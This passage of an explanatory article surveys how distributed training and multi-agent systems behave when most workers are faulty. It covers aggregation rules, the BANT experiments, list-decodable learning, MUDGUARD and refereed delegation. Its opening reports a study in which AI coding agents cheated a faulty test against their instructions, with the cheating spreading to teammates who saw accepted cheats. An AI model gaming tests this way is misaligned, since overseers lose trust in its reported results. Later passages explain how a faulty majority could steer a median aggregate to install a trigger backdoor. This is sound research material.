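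The models in these studies answered separately, so contact between them did not cause their errors to overlap. AI agents that work in teams also read each other's work, so a fault in one agent can cause a fault in another.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Correct code failed this test, and an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. Agents in a team could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected.

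Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Suppose five agents read the same record and then decide separately. The probability that most of them cheat is about 0.06% if each cheats at the 4% rate, and 99.8% at the 94% rate. A designer who tested the agents one at a time would have measured a low failure rate and concluded that a healthy majority was almost certain.

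Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. A single sentence in the instructions could also lead agents to cheat, even when they had not seen another agent's cheat. When Vaid told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. This is a clear case of common-cause failure, because every agent in a team receives the same instructions.

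Faults spread less completely in larger groups. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw six neighbours' code without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. The share of cheating agents grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, so the networks kept their healthy majority. But 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, so a vote within one neighbourhood could go wrong while most of the network was healthy. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds.

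Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often such a spread begins in ordinary use. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Mixing models might therefore slow the spread, but Vaid didn't test this in the large networks, where every agent ran on gpt-5.6-luna.

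## What happens to a training run when most workers are faulty?

Suppose five workers train a model with a single parameter. In one round, the two healthy workers report a gradient of +1 and the three faulty ones report −1. The server subtracts the combined gradient from the parameter, so a correct step would lower the parameter. The mean of the five reports is −0.2, which raises the parameter slightly. The median is −1, which raises it by as much as a correct step would have lowered it.

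In this round the robust rule does five times as much harm as the plain mean. That doesn't make the mean safer, because larger false values move it further.

| The three faulty workers report | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 and −1 | −0.2 | −1 |
| −4, −4 and −4 | −2 | −4 |
| −1, −1 and −1,000 | −200 | −1 |
| −1,000, −1,000 and −1,000 | −599.6 | −1,000 |

A single faulty worker can still move the mean to any value. The median now offers no protection either, because if the three faulty workers send the same number, that number becomes the median.

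Krum fails in the same way. With five workers, its condition n ≥ 2f + 3 allows at most f = 1, so it scores each report by summing the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The three faulty reports are identical, so each scores zero. Suppose the healthy reports are 0.9 and 1.1. Each is close to the other, but its second-nearest neighbour is a faulty report about 2 away, so they score 3.65 and 4.45. The server therefore picks a faulty report and treats the healthy pair as outliers. If only two workers were faulty and the healthy reports were 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the healthy 1.0 would win with a score of 0.02, against 3.61 for each faulty report.

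### Why nothing looks wrong

As with the sensors, a three-to-two split looks the same to the server whether the larger group is healthy or faulty. The spread of the accepted reports and the number of rejected ones don't show which group is faulty, because the server computes both from the same five numbers. Krum's winning score even looks better than usual, because the identical faulty reports are closer together than healthy reports based on different data, which never match exactly.

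The server could detect the problem from the loss, but if it has no data of its own, it has to rely on the workers to report it. The two healthy workers would report that the loss is rising, but the server has already classed them as outliers, and the three faulty workers can report that the loss is falling.

Even an accurate loss figure can fail to reveal damage to a training run. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that defective machines made the parameters drift towards different solutions while the pretraining loss stayed similar. The paper covers faulty hardware rather than a faulty majority of workers, so it shows only that a normal loss curve is weak evidence of a healthy run.

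Average accuracy can also hide damage to individual hospitals. In one of Malkani's tests with four hospitals, a single attacker kept its updates within the normal spread of the honest ones. This attack reduced average accuracy less than the others did, but under median aggregation it lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 percentage points.

### How the damage builds up

Each round starts from the parameters the previous round produced. Suppose the loss in the five-worker example is θ²/2, so the gradient is θ, and training starts at θ = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1. If all five workers were healthy, θ would fall to about 0.005 after 50 rounds. If three of them always report −1 and the server uses the median, θ rises by 0.1 per round and reaches 6 after 50 rounds, and the loss rises from 0.5 to 18.

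The healthy workers' reports rise from 1 to 6 over those rounds because the workers are correctly measuring the slope at worse and worse points. The distance between their reports and the accepted ones grows from 2 to 7, so the healthy workers look more abnormal the longer the failure lasts.

*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar cascade in federated learning when different attacks happen at once. A subtle attack gets past the filter and corrupts the shared model. Healthy clients (the workers in a federated system) then train from that model, their updates are unusually far from the rest, and a second kind of attack gets through more easily. The paper presents this as a typical scenario but doesn't measure it separately.

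Many systems also keep a reputation score for each worker and give less weight to low-scoring workers. This works well when few workers are faulty. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026), 20% of the clients began to reverse their gradients in round 10. Their scores fell from 1.0 to below 0.3 by round 30, while healthy clients' scores stayed above 0.85. Some attackers behaved honestly around rounds 40 to 50, but their scores recovered only slowly because the system averages over past behaviour.

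If a system instead judges workers by their distance from the majority, a lasting faulty majority should leave healthy workers with lower scores than faulty ones. This is an inference from how the scores work, not an experimental result. Suppose a worker's score shrinks by 10% in every round in which its report looks suspicious. After 12 rounds, the two healthy workers are at 0.28 and the three faulty ones are still at 1.0. An engineer then repairs one of the faulty workers. Three of the five are now healthy, but their scores add up to 1.56, against 2 for the two faulty ones, so a rule that weights reports by reputation still favors the faulty pair. The repaired worker disagrees with the accepted reports, so its score starts to fall. The slow recovery of scores that limited attackers' influence in the 2026 experiment would here limit the influence of healthy workers.

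There is direct evidence for parts of this:

- *DROP* (2025) points out that defences which sort updates into clusters pick the wrong cluster in rounds where attackers outnumber healthy clients. In its example this happens in about a third of rounds. Its remedy is a reputation score, which can help as long as healthy clients are the majority in most rounds.
- In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), every client that took part in a bad round loses reputation, including honest ones that happened to share it with an attacker. They regain it in later successful rounds.
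- *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) reports that in an existing system called AutoDFL, malicious participants kept scores of up to about 0.85 when the participants' data differed and the attack was stealthy.
- The survey *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) lists two common forms of collusion, in which users raise each other's scores or jointly lower somebody else's.

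*Fast, Private, and Protected* also tends to choose clients with high reputations to evaluate the model. If the reputation scores had reversed, faulty clients would do most of the evaluation.

Operators usually protect a long run by saving *checkpoints*, copies of the parameters that they can return to. A checkpoint saved after the majority failed contains the damage, and without an alarm, operators can't tell which checkpoint is the last good one. If they go back far enough but keep the same workers, the damage starts again. Both points are inferences from what a checkpoint contains. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that repeating the latest training step repaired much of the harm from hardware faults in language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Repeating a step wouldn't help against a lasting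 faulty majority, which would send bad gradients again.

More elaborate recovery methods, such as those that *PDLRecover* (2025) reviews, store the global model and every client's updates from each round and use them to rebuild a clean model. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) removes malicious clients' contributions without retraining from scratch. It relies on a detector to identify those clients first, so if the detector labeled the healthy clients malicious and the malicious ones healthy, the method would erase the healthy contributions.

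The last step, from training to use, has some experimental support. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that models trained with existing defences could still be poisoned, and it deals with identifying the malicious clients after such a model is in use.

### The BANT experiments

Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues ran the most detailed tests with both minorities and majorities of faulty workers, in *Bant* (AAAI 2026) and a longer version, *Trial and Trust* (2025). They compared standard methods with three of their own, BANT, AutoBANT and SimBANT, which use a small trusted dataset on the server to decide how much weight to give each worker.

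The experiments covered three tasks. In the first, ten clients with 5,000 images each trained a ResNet-18 neural network for 200 rounds on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. In the second, five clients, each representing a real hospital with 10,000 to 20,000 heart recordings (ECGs), trained a network for 150 rounds to detect four abnormalities. The third task was to rank search results, using a dataset of 30,000 queries.

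The faulty clients used five attacks:

- Label flipping: they train on randomly changed labels.
- Sign flipping: they send the opposite of their gradient.
- Random gradients: they send noise.
- Inner product manipulation (IPM): they send the healthy clients' average gradient multiplied by −0.5.
- "A Little Is Enough" (ALIE): they send values just far enough from the average to do harm while still looking normal.

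The longer version tested two of the attacks with the share of faulty workers below and above one half, or exactly at one half. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing is right 10% of the time.

| Method | No attack | Sign flipping, 40% faulty | Sign flipping, 60% faulty | IPM, 50% faulty | IPM, 70% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging (with the Adam optimiser) | 90.2% | 62.4% | 10.0% | 83.2% | 10.0% |
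| Centred clipping | 91.7% | 51.1% | 10.2% | 86.4% | 10.0% |
| Centred clipping with nearest-neighbour mixing | 91.5% | 82.3% | 9.8% | 92.3% | 10.1% |
| Centred clipping with bucketing | 84.5% | 81.5% | 8.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Safeguard | 91.8% | 82.6% | 10.0% | 11.2% | 10.4% |
| BANT | 86.4% | 85.6% | 84.6% | 75.1% | 72.5% |
| AutoBANT | 90.6% | 83.9% | 78.3% | 84.7% | 66.6% |
| SimBANT | 90.9% | 85.2% | 82.7% | 82.7% | 62.3% |

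When 40% of the clients flip signs, the best standard methods lose about nine points. When 60% do, every standard method in the table does no better than guessing, while BANT loses less than two points compared with no attack.

Averaging still works under IPM when 50% of clients are faulty because the attack is weak. Each faulty client sends −0.5 times the healthy average, g. If a share *a* of the clients is faulty, the overall average is (1 − a)g − 0.5ag = (1 − 1.5a)g, which points in the right direction as long as *a* is below two thirds. The average is a quarter of the correct gradient at 50%, but −0.05 times the correct gradient at 70%, so the model slowly gets worse.

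The heart recordings also fit this calculation. Molodtsov and colleagues measured success by the geometric mean of the shares of sick and of healthy patients that the model classified correctly. For atrial fibrillation, averaging scored 0.952 with three of the five hospitals sending IPM gradients and 0.197 with four. Centred clipping fell from 0.945 to 0.084, while BANT scored 0.949 and 0.946. A median would have returned the attackers' vector as soon as three of the five hospitals sent the same one. Every rule loses its guarantee at one half, but a particular rule may tolerate a larger faulty share against a particular attack.

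Training may also fail before most clients are faulty. When 40% of the clients used the ALIE attack, none of the standard methods got above 13% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the three new methods reached 86% to 88%. But when half of the clients flipped labels at random, centred clipping with mixing still reached 88.7%, probably because random mistakes partly cancel out.

Molodtsov and colleagues also tested their own methods in harder conditions. When the clients' data differed strongly, BANT's accuracy varied widely from round to round, while the other two methods reached 85% to 88%. All three learned more slowly with 100 clients.

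The comparison calls for some caution. One competing method, VR Marina, scored 10% on CIFAR-10 even without an attack, so its failures under attack are uninformative. Zeno, which also uses trusted data, discards a number of reports that the user must set. When four of five hospitals sent IPM gradients, Zeno scored 0.102 if it discarded two reports and 0.945, about as well as BANT, if it discarded three. The ECG tables also seem to contain mistakes. Safeguard's score in the same test is 0.951 in one table and 0.110 in another, and for one heart condition seven of the twelve methods have identical results under label flipping and sign flipping. These problems don't affect the main pattern in the CIFAR-10 table, although that table has no margins of error. The experiments also left out the plain median and Krum.

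### Other tests with a faulty majority

Jiang and colleagues tested the median and Bulyan by training image classifiers with 30 clients for 30 rounds. They varied the faulty share from 10% to 90%, and the faulty clients used seven attacks at once. With 90% faulty and similar data on every client, accuracy under Bulyan was no better than guessing, but the median still reached 75.7% on handwritten digits and 63.4% on pictures of clothing. Averaging with no attack reached 98.6% and 90.0%.

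The median could do well with only three healthy clients out of 30 because the faulty clients' models differed from each other and several of the attacks were mild. Some clients only added a little noise to a properly trained model, others halved its parameters, and others trained on data that was still half correct. The median of such a mixture can easily be close to a healthy value. But this isn't reliable. On traffic signs, with 43 classes, the median scored just 0.4%.

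In a smaller test on digits, one healthy client trained with seven faulty ones, each using a different attack, and the clients' data differed greatly. The median and Bulyan both scored 9.5%. Jiang and colleagues had to modify Bulyan because its usual condition can't hold with so many faulty clients. In nine of the ten rounds, Bulyan selected the client that added slight noise, and in the other it selected the one that shrank its parameters, so it never selected the healthy client.

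Malkani's hospital results compare attackers by their share of the data instead of by the number of clients. When the attacker was the hospital with more than half of the skin images, accuracy with the data-weighted median fell from 48.9% to about 12%, close to guessing, under every attack except ALIE. When pairs of the other five hospitals attacked, each pair holding at most 31.5% of the data, accuracy with the same rule did not measurably fall.

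The decline can also be gradual. *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) reports tests with up to 80% malicious clients, in which its method's predictions became less accurate as the malicious share increased.

### Stalled, diverging or steered

A faulty majority can make training stall or diverge. Training *stalls* if the faulty reports cancel the healthy ones, as IPM does to an average when exactly two thirds of the clients are faulty. It *diverges* if the parameters keep moving away from a good solution, as θ did in the five-worker example. An accuracy of 10% on ten classes is consistent with either outcome, but Molodtsov and colleagues also plotted the loss, and they describe the existing methods as diverging as the number of attackers grows.

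Attackers may instead want a working model that does what they choose. If the server aggregates with the median, a majority can install such a model in one round. Suppose the current parameters are x, the learning rate is γ and the attackers want the parameters y. They all send (x − y)/γ, which becomes the median, and the server subtracts γ times this value from x to get y. With x = 1 and γ = 0.1, three workers that send −60 move the parameter to 7. The target y can be any model of the same size, including one that performs well on ordinary inputs and misbehaves only on those with a secret trigger.

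The experiments with faulty majorities provide little evidence about this outcome. Jiang and colleagues included clients that planted such triggers, but reported overall accuracy and how often the server chose a faulty client, not whether the triggers worked. Farhadkhani and colleagues made a model misread digits, but their experiment had only one attacker. A majority can steer a median as a matter of arithmetic, but how often anyone would manage it in practice is unknown.

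All the tests of faulty majorities are simulations. Molodtsov and colleagues simulated the whole network on one server, and Malkani used real hospital data but invented the attacks and trained only simple models. These tests are good evidence of how aggregation rules respond to a given set of worker reports, because a rule computes the same result wherever the reports come from. They are much weaker evidence of which reports a real failure would produce. A bug in shared software could make most workers send the same wrong gradient, which would be as bad as a coordinated attack, while unrelated hardware faults would probably do less harm.

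Operators of a real system would probably also notice a classifier reduced to guessing, since most people test a model before releasing it, but a model steered toward an attacker's goal could pass the same test.

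## What lets a system work when most of its nodes are faulty?

Methods that tolerate a faulty majority, even for a single round, all get around the two-worlds argument. Some keep a little trusted data on the server. Others return several answers, use information from earlier rounds, or repeat a disputed calculation.

### Trusted data on the server

In training, the trusted reference can be a small clean dataset. Zeno, which Xie, Koyejo and Gupta published in 2019, was an early example. As Molodtsov and colleagues describe it, the server scores each incoming gradient using a validation set, excludes or gives less weight to workers with very low scores, and averages the rest. Faulty workers can't override these scores, however many there are. But the operator has to decide how many gradients to discard, and any bad gradient that remains goes into an ordinary average.

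FLTrust, from 2021, does not need such a number. The server computes an update on its own clean data and weights each worker's update by its *cosine similarity* to the server's update. This similarity is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.

Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024) write in *LiD-FL* that FLTrust can tolerate more than half of the workers being faulty, but Molodtsov and colleagues write that it relies on a healthy majority. In their heart-recording test, FLTrust scored only 0.061 when four of the five hospitals sent IPM gradients. But FLTrust compares each update with the server's, not with the other workers', so a faulty majority alone shouldn't make it fail. The server had just 100 recordings, from a dataset outside the five hospitals, and these may have given FLTrust a poor direction to compare with.

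### How BANT assigns trust

BANT tests what each gradient would do to the model. Its *trial loss* f̂(x) is the average loss on the server's trusted data when the model has parameters x. In each round, the server sends out x, receives a gradient gᵢ from each worker i, and does the following.

1. It computes f̂(x) − f̂(x − γgᵢ), the amount by which the trial loss would fall if the server followed worker i alone. Here γ is the learning rate.
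2. It replaces negative amounts with zero and divides the rest by their total, so that they add up to 1. If no gradient lowers the trial loss, every worker gets 1/n.
3. It updates each worker's *trust score* to (1 − β) times the old score plus β times the number from step 2. All scores start at 1/n, and β lies between 0 and 1.
4. It multiplies each gradient that lowered the trial loss by its worker's trust score, adds these up and takes a step. It ignores all the other gradients.

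In the earlier example with five workers, the loss is θ²/2, θ starts at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. Two healthy workers report +1 and three faulty ones report −1. If the trial loss is also θ²/2, following a healthy worker would lower it from 0.5 to 0.405, and following a faulty one would raise it to 0.605. Step 2 therefore gives each healthy worker 0.5 and each faulty one 0. With β = 0.5, the trust scores become 0.35 for healthy workers and 0.10 for faulty ones, and θ moves to 0.93. The median would have moved θ the wrong way, to 1.1.

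Scores carry over from earlier steps because a healthy worker can draw an unlucky mini-batch and raise the trial loss by accident. This also lets a worker keep part of its score after it starts to attack, so step 4 also checks the current gradient. Molodtsov and colleagues could prove convergence for this version only for convex losses. Their second method, AutoBANT, carries no scores over. It chooses all the weights together to minimize the trial loss after the step, and its proof also covers non-convex losses. SimBANT compares the predictions of each worker's updated model on the trial data with those of the server's updated model.

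BANT's guarantee requires only one healthy worker in each round. The theory counts the server as a worker and assumes it is healthy, so in practice the requirement is a trustworthy server. More healthy workers still lower the error bound, which has a term proportional to n/G, where n is the number of workers and G is the smallest number of healthy workers in any round. With ten workers, that term is ten times as large when only one is healthy as when all are. AutoBANT's bound doesn't contain this factor.

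The server does the extra work, computing the trial loss once for the current model and once for each worker. With ten workers and 500 trial images, that takes 5,500 forward passes per round.

### How good does the trusted data have to be?

Part of BANT's error never disappears, however long training lasts. The bound contains 3δ₁ + 4ζ(N), where δ₁ measures how much the healthy workers' gradients differ from one another and ζ(N) is the error from having only N trusted examples. ζ(N) shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N.

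The experiments needed little trusted data. For the photographs, the server had 500 images, while the clients had 50,000 between them. For the heart recordings, the server had 100 from PTB-XL, a public dataset, while each hospital had at least 10,000 of its own. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MUDGUARD*, make the common objection that giving the server a dataset like the clients' violates the basic premise of federated learning, in which nobody shares their data. Using public recordings from elsewhere partly answers this objection, because the hospitals don't have to share theirs.

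Earlier methods of this kind dealt with differences between workers by requiring the server to hold a representative sample of everyone's data. Molodtsov and colleagues consider this unrealistic and assume only that the workers' data are similar. *The search for an antidote to Byzantine attacks* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, the university where some of them work, explains the difference using hospitals. Older methods in effect assumed that every hospital sees the same kinds of patients, whereas BANT assumes that different hospitals' patients differ but have something in common.

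However, a larger sample doesn't correct a systematic gap in the data. Suppose the trial data contain no cases of some rare disease. A hospital whose update improves only the diagnosis of that disease gets no credit for it. A faulty hospital could even teach the model to misdiagnose the disease and keep a high trust score, as long as its update also lowered the trial loss. It could do the same with an update that makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a secret trigger. None of the five attacks in the BANT experiments was of this kind, so the good results are little evidence of how BANT would handle one.

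Reusing the trusted data can also cause problems. Zeno draws a new validation sample in each round and uses it to choose the next parameters. According to Molodtsov and colleagues, its published proof treats the loss on that sample as an unbiased estimate of the true loss, even though the server chose the parameters because they did well on it. BANT keeps one fixed sample, and its proof bounds the difference between the loss on that sample and the true loss.

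### Why not train on the trusted data alone?

A server with a small trusted dataset could train on that data alone, but its gradients would be noisy, and the total noise grows with the number of parameters. The workers have far more data between them, so the server benefits from using as much of it as it safely can.

In *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, Liu and colleagues handle a faulty majority by dividing up the directions in which the gradient can point. Faulty workers can shift the average gradient a long way only by spreading the workers' gradients out in some direction, which makes that direction suspicious.

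1. The server finds the p directions in which the reports vary most.
2. If the variation is above a threshold in all p of them, the server removes some reports, most often those farthest out in these directions, and starts again.
3. Otherwise, it uses its own clean gradient for these p directions and the average of the remaining reports for all the others.

The number p has to be greater than 8/α, where α is the healthy share of the workers. If 20% are healthy, 41 directions are enough, so even in a model with a million parameters the clean data only have to settle 41 directions out of a million. If the faulty workers are a random selection, the error in the estimated gradient is at most of the order of

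(σ/√α) · (1/√N + 1/√s),

where σ measures the noise in the gradient from one example, N is the number of clean examples and s is the number each worker holds. The corresponding bound for Zeno is larger by a factor of √d, where d is the number of parameters. That is a factor of 1,000 for a model with a million. Liu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on their bound by more than a constant factor in general.

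The guarantee requires that all the data come from the same distribution and that the attackers not know the clean dataset. It also requires at least on the order of d/α workers, which would mean millions of workers for that model. The guarantee is therefore more useful for small models than for large neural networks.

### A list of answers

When four sensors report 10, 10, 20 and 20, a server without trusted data can still narrow the room's temperature to either 10 or 20 degrees. This list contains the right answer in both worlds, so the two-worlds argument doesn't rule it out. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, developed this idea, called *list-decodable learning*, for data with many dimensions. A share α of the data is healthy, the rest can be anything, and the algorithm must return a short list with at least one accurate answer.

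The list needs about 1/α entries because any tight cluster that contains a share α of the data might be the healthy part, and at most 1/α such clusters can exist without overlapping. In the example where six sensors report 10, 10, 20, 20, 30 and 30, a third of the sensors are healthy, so the list has three entries.

Faulty data can't completely obscure the right answer. Faulty points that resemble the healthy data can shift the estimate only a little, while those that are very different form a separate cluster that the algorithm can set aside. Charikar and colleagues prove that, for estimating a mean, the best entry on the list has an error at most on the order of σ√(log(2/α)/α), where α is the healthy share of the data and σ limits the spread of the healthy data in any direction. This bound grows by a factor of about 2.7 when the healthy share falls from 40% to 10%. The algorithm also needs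 at least about d/α data points, where d is the number of dimensions.

The system can then use a little outside information to choose an entry from the list. Charikar and colleagues call this *semi-verified* learning and expect that about log(m) verified data points are enough to choose among m candidates. The number grows slowly because each additional point makes it much less likely that any given wrong candidate still looks best. Going from 5 candidates to 50 requires about 2.4 times as many points. In some problems, a single verified point is enough.

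Conversely, a server with no verified points can use random guesses in their place. Suppose three verified points would be enough to solve a problem, and 20% of the server's data are healthy. About one random triple in 125 then consists entirely of healthy points, so if the server solves the problem for several hundred random triples, at least one of the solutions is very likely to be good. This list of solutions is much longer than 1/α, but the server needs no special algorithm to produce it.

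Selecting carefully from a list doesn't help if every entry is inaccurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms could produce only low-accuracy lists, so the answers people selected from them also had large errors. It studies how accurate the lists can be, both in principle and with a practical amount of computation.

### Voting for models

LiD-FL applies the same idea to federated learning. The server has no data and keeps a list of q models. Each round works as follows.

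1. The server picks one model and one client at random, and the client trains that model on its own data.
2. The server adds the result to the list, which now has q + 1 models.
3. It sends the whole list to all the clients, and each votes for one model. Healthy clients vote for the model with the lowest loss on their own validation data.
4. The server deletes the model with the fewest votes.

If a share γ of the clients is healthy, q must be at least 1/γ, rounded down. The table shows why this is enough with 35 clients when all the healthy ones vote for the same model. However the faulty clients vote, they are too few to push every other model ahead of that one.

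| Healthy clients | Models kept (q) | Candidates in each vote | Votes for the best model, at least | Votes for the weakest other model, at most | Chance of a useful round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 | 2 | 21 | 14 | 60% |
| 14 | 2 | 3 | 14 | 10 | 20% |
| 7 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4% |

A round is useful if the server picks both the best model and a healthy client, which happens with probability γ/q, so progress is slow when most clients are faulty. Only one client trains in each round, but all clients must download and test every model.

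Liu, Shan and colleagues prove that the best model on the list approaches the optimum, up to an error that depends on the noise in the gradients and in the clients' tests. The proof requires strongly convex losses and clients whose data come from the same distribution. It also requires enough clients, and they must estimate each model's loss reliably. With 14 healthy clients out of 35 and two models on the list, each estimate must be accurate with a probability above 94%.

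The tests of LiD-FL used 35 clients, 60% of them faulty, and a dataset of handwritten characters in 62 classes. A small neural network trained with LiD-FL reached at least 71% accuracy under each of six attacks. Averaging, two kinds of median and a rule that limits the length of updates each fell to 1% or less under at least one of the attacks. But when the attackers sent random noise, the length-limiting rule reached 78%, compared with 71% for LiD-FL. In the main tests, the attackers always voted for the worst model. When they voted at random for any model except the best, LiD-FL's accuracy under one attack fell from 72% to 60%.

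These figures are for the best model on the final list, which the experimenters picked using test data. In practice, each client would test the models on its own data and choose one. That is reasonable for a hospital that knows its records are sound, so LiD-FL's trusted reference is each healthy client's own data.

### A separate model for each group

MUDGUARD sorts the clients' updates into groups, combines the updates within each group, and sends each client its own group's result, so the clients don't have to choose between results. With the four sensors, it would return 10 to the first pair and 20 to the second. Whichever pair is healthy gets the right answer, and the servers never identify which one it is.

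Wang and colleagues emphasize that MUDGUARD doesn't identify the healthy group, because a group's size doesn't indicate whether it is healthy when most clients may be faulty. The method suits hospitals that want a model for their own use. It wouldn't help an outsider who needs one model and has no data, because they would still have to pick a group.

The servers form the groups by measuring how similar each pair of updates is and applying DBSCAN, a standard algorithm that clusters points that lie close together. In tests on handwritten digits with 100 clients, 60 of them faulty, the healthy clients' models were 95.2% to 97.9% accurate under seven attacks. Forty healthy clients training without attackers reached 97.7%. With 90 faulty clients, the healthy clients' accuracy ranged from 93.7% to 97.1%.

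The grouping is imperfect, especially early in training, when healthy and faulty updates still look alike. It did worst against an attack that adds unusual but realistic images with false labels. With 90 faulty clients, 9.3% of the attackers' chosen images fooled the healthy group's model. The tests also didn't include the "A Little Is Enough" attack, whose updates look so normal that the faulty clients might join the healthy group and outnumber the healthy clients in it.

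MUDGUARD also protects the privacy of the updates by splitting each one among more than two servers, so that no single server can read it. The usual requirement then applies to the servers, more than half of which must be healthy. The cryptography also adds time and communication. One round of training on small photographs took 48 seconds and 5,909 megabytes, compared with 24 seconds and 758 megabytes for ordinary federated learning.

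### Surviving an unlucky round

If a server samples only a few clients in a round and most of them are faulty, it can still use what other clients sent in earlier rounds.

DeMoA, a method from Otsuka and colleagues, stores the latest momentum vector (the running average of gradients) from every client. In each round, the server updates the vectors of the clients it contacts, then applies a robust rule to all the stored vectors, old and new. Suppose 5 of 25 clients are faulty and the server contacts only three clients, all of them faulty. A rule that used only the new reports would have no healthy vectors to work with, but DeMoA applies its rule to 20 healthy vectors and 5 faulty ones, as in every other round.

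Old vectors are less accurate because the model has changed since they were sent. If each client takes part in a tenth of the rounds, ten rounds pass on average between its reports. DeMoA therefore multiplies every stored vector by 1 − αp in each round, where p is the chance that a client is contacted and α sets how much a new gradient counts. With p = 0.1 and α = 0.5, a vector loses 5% per round. A client that takes part adds half of its new gradient, which averages 5% of a gradient per round, so the losses and additions balance.

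Otsuka and colleagues tested DeMoA with 25 clients, 20% of them faulty, where each client had a 10% chance of being contacted. Ordinary methods collapsed within the first pass through the data. DeMoA usually reached the highest accuracy but did poorly with some aggregation rules. The proof covers a much smaller share of faulty clients than the experiments. In an illustration from the paper, with α = 1 and a typical aggregation rule, that share must be below 1/(600(1 − p)), which is less than 0.2% for p = 0.1. The server also has to store one vector per client, which takes about 40 terabytes for a million phones and a model with ten million parameters.

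In *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023), Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues store just one vector, the server's current estimate of the gradient. In most rounds, each client reports only how much its gradient has changed since the last step, and the server *clips* the reports, shortening any whose length exceeds a limit proportional to the distance the parameters have just moved. If the loss is smooth, a short step can change a healthy client's gradient only a little, so healthy reports can fit within the limit.

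Suppose again that the loss is θ²/2, θ is 1 and the server's estimate of the gradient is also 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, θ moves to 0.9, so the gradient changes by −0.1. The server clips reported changes to a length of 0.1. If it contacts only a faulty client, which reports a change of +1,000, the server clips this to +0.1, and its estimate rises to 1.1 when it should have fallen to 0.9. The next step is slightly too long but still goes in the right direction.

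If this happened in every round, the estimate would grow by 10% each time, θ would pass the correct value of 0 in the eighth round, and after twelve rounds the loss would be higher than at the start. To prevent this, the server occasionally contacts a larger group and replaces its estimate with a robust combination of their full gradients. The server does no clipping in these rounds, so most of the larger group must be healthy.

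Otsuka and colleagues criticise this method because it needs large batches of data or full gradients, which are inefficient for deep learning. They tested a version with momentum, for which there is no proof. It remained stable in most cases but was less accurate than DeMoA, and even without faulty clients it had the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared. They attribute the low accuracy to clipping, which also distorts healthy reports unless the operator chooses the limit carefully.

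Both methods require that fewer than half of all clients be faulty, because the stored information came from those same clients. If most of them have always been faulty, most of DeMoA's stored vectors are false, and so are most of the full gradients that Malinovsky and colleagues use to correct their estimate.

### Repeating a disputed calculation

Suppose a company pays two data centres to train the same model on the same data, and they return different results. The company could find out which is wrong by repeating the whole training run, but if it could do that, it wouldn't have needed the data centres. *Refereed delegation*, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described in 2013, avoids most of this work. Both data centres began with the same model and data, so there must be a first step where they started from the same numbers and got different results, and a referee has to repeat only that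 step.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to machine learning. The referee, which can be the company itself, finds the disputed step.

1. Each data centre sends *hashes* of its saved checkpoints. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it is practically impossible to find a different file with the same code. The referee looks for the last checkpoint on which they agree.
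2. Both data centres rerun the stretch of training after that checkpoint, save more checkpoints along the way and send their hashes. They repeat this until they have narrowed the dispute to a single training step.
3. They send hashes for every operation within that step, such as each matrix multiplication, and the referee finds the first one that differs.
4. If the data centres disagree about which operation to perform or which inputs to use, the referee checks this against the company's model and the earlier hashes. If they disagree only about the result, it repeats that one operation.

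With 100 checkpoints at each stage, the referee needs three stages to find the disputed step among a million. The data centres rerun about 1% of the training, but they have to store several terabytes of checkpoints for a model with eight billion parameters.

If at least one data centre is healthy, the referee accepts its result, however many are faulty. A healthy data centre could win against 99 faulty ones, even if all 99 returned the same false model and would have won a vote. If all of them are faulty, the company ends up with a wrong result, and if they all return the same one, there is no dispute for the referee to settle. Arun and colleagues therefore stress that the providers should be unlikely to collude or share faults, which could happen if they rent machines in the same building.

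The method works only if healthy machines produce identical results down to the last bit, which they often don't. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so without a fix the referee would find disputes between healthy data centres. Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a software library that makes every machine add in the same order.

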